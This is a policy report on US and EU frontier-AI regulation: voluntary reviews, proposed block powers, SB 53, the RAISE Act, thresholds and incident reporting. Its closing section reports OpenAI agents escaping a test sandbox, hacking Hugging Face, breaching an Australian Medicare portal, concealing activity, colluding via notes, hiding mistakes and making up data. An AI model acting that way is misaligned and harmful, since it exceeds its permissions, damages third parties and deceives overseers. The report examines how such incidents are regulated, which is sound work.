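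The group adopted its charter on 15 October, so the 120 days end in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system through which companies warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". They did not discuss any new law or rule at the meeting, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that reported late.

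The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after a meeting with the signatories. (The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.) Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The White House used softer wording for the boards, writing that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same January date, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

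The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will apply. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the announcement also set no date for the auditors to finish. Once the deadlines pass, outsiders will be able to tell whether the companies have set up the four layers, but they will need the auditors' findings to judge whether the controls work.

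### Who supports the approach

The companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework, according to Nolan, and six companies signed the accord. Their support is real, but most of them want something more or different in the long run.

Google has cooperated with the process and has not publicly resisted it. Forlini reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release in July. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wants an independent, industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. He would update existing laws to deal with harms from particular uses, such as harms to children. Like the accord, Walker's plan keeps audits voluntary, but a specialised body would do the checking instead of the NSA.

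OpenAI took part in the GPT-5.6 preview and signed the accord, but it sees voluntary review as a step toward legislation. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wants one national standard to replace differing state laws, which he says are hard to enforce and draw resources away from safety work. Under the plan he describes, a few large states would first pass similar laws, and Congress would then adopt their shared provisions nationwide.

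OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to prefer a settled process, even a demanding one. Before the August meeting, both were unhappy with what they saw as inconsistent safety reviews, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). A developer can't plan a launch around a phone call from the Commerce Secretary, but it can plan around a review if it knows officials want the model for at most 30 days.

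Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to a coalition that opposes early restrictions on open-weight models, and the reported framework imposes none. At the signing of the accord, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg instead stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic also signed, although it favours mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence that a company thinks voluntary measures are enough.

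### Whether a company can refuse

Critics with quite different politics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate, but argues that together the steps do. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and has shown that it can take a model off the market, so he sees an implied threat in every later request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors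 de facto licensing regime".

The administration replies, as it did over GPT-5.6, that the order's provisions are voluntary and that companies make their own decisions. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) noted in July that Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

The administration is right about the law, because nothing in the order's third section obliges a developer to submit a model or wait for an answer. The practical evidence supports the critics, though it is thin. Anthropic disputed the officials' concern in June and received a licence requirement the same day, while OpenAI accepted a limited preview and released its model to everyone 13 days later. Both cases predate the framework. The first also involved a reported jailbreak and suspicions about foreign access,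 so it doesn't show that officials punish a company merely for staying out of a review. Kessler's remark to Congress about the "tools" available against companies outside the process comes closer to showing that.

A defender of the approach could argue that the pressure is useful, because a purely optional review would miss the developers least willing to cooperate. But this gives up part of the claim that companies keep the final decision, and it weakens the argument that consent makes them more open. When the House committee asked Kessler about the analysis behind the June directive, he pointed to CAISI, the body to which developers hand models with their safeguards removed. A company that expects its test results to support a licence requirement has a reason to share less. The order provides for restrictions on how the government uses its access, and these could stop officials from using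 a voluntary test to justify an export control. Only people who have seen the framework know whether it contains a restriction of that kind.

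## The case for a legal power to block unsafe releases

Under voluntary review, a company can release a model that officials have found dangerous. Supporters of a legal power to stop or recall models think the company is badly placed to decide whether to release it, because the company earns the revenue while other people bear much of the harm. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital network, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. They could sue the developer, but they would have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, and a large enough disaster could cause more damage than the company could pay for. A developer that delays a launch for safety reasons may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

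A voluntary promise is easy to keep until a test finds a serious problem just before a launch. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, joined other groups in writing to the Senate that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they asked Congress to have the government set mandatory safety standards and to require independent audits.

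The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and xAI a failing one, although both are American companies working under much the same laws. The institute takes a side in this debate, but such a wide gap suggests that safety depends a good deal on who runs the company.

Some companies hold back a release even when it costs them money. Anthropic limited access to its first Mythos model to selected organisations for months, though no law required this. Supporters of legislation can accept this point, because they want the law mainly for the least careful developer.

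### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency laws. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so early rules would probably have missed the important ones. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws proved that the risks are real. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and models acting outside human control may come shortly after.

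He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. A government agency could do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private evaluators. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report incidents promptly.

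Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's detailed framework, would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations whose developers earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The framework describes a power to "block or deter" a release, which leaves room for a weaker version that relies on penalties, and it allows for the possibility that lawmakers might start with a lighter approach.

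Amodei is also wary of the officials who would hold this power. He would limit it to the four risks and wants "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", though the essay doesn't specify them. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it already does much of the testing the rules would require and some competitors do not. But the proposal would also let officials block Anthropic's models.

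Two days after the essay appeared, officials in effect did so under export law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but calls the June directive a "standardless" letter based on contested facts. He argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a defined process, but he leaves open whether there should be a licensing regime at all. He wants a statute to limit a power that officials are already using, whereas Amodei's reasons for wanting one include giving the state a power it lacks.

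### Hazard levels and resident examiners

A third proposal would involve the government earlier, while a company is still building the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short paper with no named author, argues that AI has no common measure of danger. Each developer decides for itself when a model is dangerous and how much protection is enough.

The paper proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels within six months. Each level would come with required safeguards, as nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels do. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check it against real incidents.

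Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. With full access to facilities and models, they would test whether the safeguards match each model's level. The paper limits their work to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions. The idea comes from bank supervision, nuclear plants and the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would also need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

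Examiners of this kind could have seen the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. But the paper doesn't define any of the levels or explain who could stop a release if an examiner and a company disagreed.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a bill in July 2026 that does answer the second question, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license independent verifiers. Larger companies would have the same duties as smaller ones, plus additional duties.

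| Developer | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; file a disclosure statement |
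| Very large | Over 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Under the bill, a developer doesn't need approval to release a model. The verifier judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk and recommends corrections. The developer must respond within 14 days. The bill doesn't require it to make the corrections, although the Under Secretary's rules could in some circumstances. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

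The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use inside the company. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can act without the Under Secretary's agreement. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing help with certain weapons that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

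By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak would have fallen well short of this. But Anthropic's main argument in June, that other public models could find the same flaws, might not have settled the matter. The bill excludes risks from information available elsewhere only if the other source is not an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic would have had to argue instead that help from a rival's public model counts as "publicly available".

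An order goes through two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. The order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
2. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. The Secretary must publish it, with redactions where necessary.

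Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Companies could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June could therefore begin and end without court review on any other grounds.

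Orders also cover modified versions of the model and, in most cases, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. They bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

One clause makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would stop officials from using export law instead, but it might not have prevented the June directive. Lutnick's letter cited possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, which officials could argue is a separate reason for restricting a model.

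The bill went to two House committees and was still pending there when LegiScan recorded its status in *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December Representative Lori Trahan had revised it and that Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original with her, had not formally signed on to the new version. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, but the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

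Two other proposals would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies, much as the hazard-level paper suggests. It would also let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve.

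In September, senators working on their own bill discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

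### The EU AI Act in force

The European Union already has a statute of this kind. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. The American bill would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models might no longer be covered.

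Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its infrastructure against attack, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. None of these duties requires a provider to wait for approval before releasing a model.

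These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since then, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. It can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

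The EU AI Act calls even a recall a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring it. A provider can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The promises Anthropic made to Lutnick in June were not legally binding.

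The AI Office intends to talk with providers before using these powers. In guidance on the August change, the European Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and that in this respect "nothing changes in August". The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise expects the office to use formal powers only where the dialogues fail (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It is unclear whether the office has used any of these powers yet. Because it prefers to settle problems by talking, a lack of fines in the first months would be weak evidence that companies comply.

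The French company Mistral came last in the grades the Future of Life Institute published in July, although it works under the most developed AI law, the EU AI Act. That result is awkward for supporters of legislation. Enforcement began a month after the grades were published, so they show that a legal duty may achieve little without enforcement. Later grades will be a better test of the Act.

### What regulators of drugs, aircraft and reactors measure

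Most of these proposals borrow from older fields in which a regulator can refuse approval and usually has something definite to measure.

| Field | What officials measure | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Benefit and harm in controlled trials on patients with a particular condition | Trials comparing what people can do with and without a model | Nobody can let volunteers finish a weapon, and a model has countless uses |
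| Aircraft | Strength under set loads; the chance of catastrophic failure, which should be around one in a billion flight hours | Rates of failure in safety tests | People deliberately search for the rare failure |
| Nuclear facilities | The amount and form of radioactive material; the calculated chance and effects of an accident | Computing used in training; tests of dangerous abilities | The danger from a given amount of computing changes as methods improve |

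The aircraft comparison works better for loss of control than for misuse. An FAA certificate mainly shows that a design will not fail in normal service or foreseeable emergencies, and engineers can estimate failure rates because metal does not adapt to evade a test. Someone trying to jailbreak a model, by contrast, keeps trying until a safeguard fails. A low failure rate across thousands of random requests is therefore not very reassuring if an attacker can find a request that works and repeat it.

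The agencies would at least have a starting point for hazard levels. Toh and Jain note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and controls. But each company wrote its own, so a "Critical" model at one has no official counterpart at another. Biosafety levels work across laboratories because specialists broadly agree on how readily an organism infects people, how ill it makes them and whether a treatment exists. The agencies would have to reach similar agreement about AI models within six months.

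Bank supervision, which the hazard-level paper mentions only briefly, is probably the closest match. Bank examiners use numbers, but they also judge whether managers understand their risks and whether internal controls work. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would do something similar. Such judgements can justify ordering a company to improve its controls, but they are a less certain basis for blocking a particular model's release.

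### Delay and missing expertise

Amodei raises the objection about delay himself. He writes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written too early can impose burdens without reducing the real dangers. He has seen this in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. A company can revise such a policy much more easily than Congress can revise a law. Drug regulation also illustrates the risk of delay, since by his account a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the process.

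He replies that the law should be narrow, covering four risks and setting a threshold that exempts small developers. Authorised private evaluators could also add capacity faster than a single agency. The FRONTIER Act reduces delay further by letting companies release models without approval, but this makes it less effective against irreversible harm, such as the publication of dangerous weights. A licensing system like Schiff's would require review before such weights were published, but it would also delay every other covered release.

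The law could also take effect late, after several more generations of models have come out. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for writing rules, and very large developers could then have up to a year to comply after the first verifier with spare capacity gets its licence.

Expertise is the harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements of a proposed federal framework depend on things that do not yet exist, including evaluation methods for severe risks, measures of loss of control and of AI systems improving themselves, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take several years to develop.

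Microsoft signed a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI in May and now wants government testing of the most advanced models to be mandatory before release. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should invest in staff and secure facilities and start from the standards and practices industry has already developed, while keeping authority over the requirements. This would save time, but a regulator that learns its methods from the companies may also adopt their blind spots. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this risk. It requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and has Congress's auditors report each year on whether they are. It may be hard to find enough people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that make them.

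Both bills would let the government stop a model before this expertise is in place. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, and the FRONTIER Act sets no waiting period for them. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order needs no technical assessment, and a final order needs one only if the Secretary has already published methods relevant to the finding.

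## The case for disclosure and incident reporting instead of approval

If officials cannot yet judge a frontier model reliably, they could start by collecting information and leave the release decision to the company. Developers would have to publish how they manage severe risks, report serious incidents quickly and let employees raise concerns. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws along these lines.

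Disclosure burdens developers much less than approval does. The largest developers already write safety frameworks and publish reports on new models, so a law mainly makes the others do the same. A company can publish its report on launch day without waiting for an official to approve the release. If lawmakers ask a useless question, companies only waste some staff time answering it.

Disclosure rules may also last longer than rules that name a particular test, which become obsolete once models outgrow the test or learn to recognise it. A law that requires a company to describe its current tests and explain any changes can stay the same while the methods improve.

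The information should also help lawmakers write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets a government learn while it waits. But a company can describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway, so the approach works only if society can survive the dangers that appear in the meantime.

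### What California and New York require

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws share most of their definitions. Both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and both put most of the duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

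| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
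| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | No section on them |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement at least every two years and pay the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

Under both laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about that, and how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say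 how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

A company can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about it. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but the company still writes them and can choose easy ones or weaken existing ones. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. If a company made such a change to its published framework, SB 53 would require it to explain the change but would not prevent it.

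Both laws require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The threshold is the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage.
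- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

The first kind is narrow. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to tell the state under this heading unless somebody was hurt. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but both states can fine only large ones for failing to do so.

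SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who reported monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. But the act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who is protected. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on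 California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law.

Lawmakers softened both laws before they took effect. They dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

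The public will see little of what companies report to the states. Both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. California officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but those copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The annual summaries will be anonymised and aggregated. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose it was.

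*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, warns that reporting could become a formality, with companies filing quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. It argues that the reports will be useful only if the Office of Emergency Services analyses them and shares what it learns.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict. The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single national framework. It argues that 50 sets of rules would hold back innovation and make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. IAPP reported that a White House order of late 2025 sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

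An executive order can direct federal lawyers and money, but only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state law. Congress had passed no such act by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that California's laws are among the targets of the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force.

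The argument about start-ups is weak for these two laws because most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument about inconsistent rules is stronger, since a company must meet a 72-hour deadline in one state and a 15-day deadline in another. Both laws partly address this by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard as a substitute if it is about as strict or stricter. No general federal duty of this kind exists yet.

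### The first year of SB 53

Ziosi and colleagues published their study in November 2026, about a year after SB 53 passed. They call the law's approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The study is mainly a guide to implementing the law, so it gives little evidence on whether SB 53 has made models safer. They argue that California's early choices, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incoming reports, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

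The study supports SB 53 as a first step but finds that California still needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the result, including one writer now at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now at OpenAI. These moves don't undermine the argument, but they show that few people know the subject and that they move readily between checking companies and working for them.

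California's SB 813 sets up a system for the state to approve independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Moses notes that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. So for now, SB 53 relies heavily on trust, and the means of verification are not yet in place.

### A threshold that many frontier models do not reach

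On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of these models advanced the frontier. If so, a state law that uses that threshold to define frontier models can miss many of them.

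Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count both stages toward the threshold, along with any later fine-tuning or other material modification. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, the Claude models in question are still below the threshold, because Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*).

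Suppose a company uses 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the first stage of a model's training and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth below the state threshold, so neither law treats the model as a frontier model. That total is still nine times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the company later used another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to improve the model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the state duties would begin to apply.

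Better training methods widen the gap. If the computing needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. The later model would be just as dangerous but fall outside the law. The Reason Foundation predicted this problem and added that a fixed threshold would still catch older, inefficient models.

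Anthropic may still be a frontier developer. Both laws cover a company once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, pointed out that Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out that Fable and Mythos exceed it. But companies must publish a framework and report incidents only for models above the threshold. For smaller models, SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents. Its whistleblower chapter covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so an employee could be protected for reporting an incident that the company need not report.

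Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) relied on analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold. Kaplan now writes that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high. In practice, regulators have to accept a company's own figure unless they can inspect its records.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would cover the model in the example. Smaller companies would face few extra duties, because the $500 million revenue test would still exempt them from most of the law. But as training methods improve, this threshold would become outdated too.

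### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Training computation is also a poor guide to what a company does with a model before release. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the framework would give Washington a closer look at this work while the federal task force on AI decides how the government should deal with developers.

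The proposal is meant to reveal progress before a public release. If AI systems do more of the research, a company's AI capabilities could grow quickly between releases, and a report published at launch would come too late to warn anyone. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover the risks of internal use, but the law does not require companies to report how much of their research their models do.

Anthropic has published some figures of this kind voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its internal risk teams have.

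The share of research that AI performs is hard to define. A model could write nearly all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment, so measuring code would give a very different answer from measuring decisions. If each company picked its own measure, officials could follow one company over time but could not compare companies. A legal duty to report this share could set a common definition. The reports would also cover some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so officials would probably have to receive the details in confidence and publish only summaries.

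### How reporting worked in the 2026 incidents

Several incidents in 2026 showed how reporting works in practice. In the best known, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced the behaviour to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own test.

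OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account gives no date. California did not require a report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, could arguably apply. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, although KQED describes it as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, and outside investigators found that the agents had concealed some of their activity. A lawyer could argue that this concealment was reportable if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the state uses the same definition.

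A report in May might have prevented the attack. Outside experts could have pressed OpenAI to isolate the test systems, and other companies could have watched for intrusions. But a duty to report only serious harm would not have led to a report in May, because no such harm had occurred yet. The duty would also have to cover near misses and unexplained attempts to escape controls, which would leave officials with many minor reports to sort through.

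It is still unclear how much OpenAI understood in May. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident with the company's permission, but their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation. Unlike invited researchers, a regulator with a legal right to records could decide for itself which months to examine.

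An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". With prompt notice, officials could have examined the portal's records and closed the weakness three months earlier.

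A reporting deadline would have helped only if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September, and it is unclear when the company found out. Under both state laws, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore report late without breaking the law. Neither law requires a developer to tell a foreign government or the organisation its model broke into. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would not necessarily have led anyone to tell the Australian government either.

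OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the last four "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The company began reporting more systematically in September, under a policy that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The first six reports included cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News).

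That policy covers much more than either state law, which suggests that companies can report less serious incidents without great difficulty. But OpenAI decides which cases fit the policy and can change it at any time. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked the company in September to another incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

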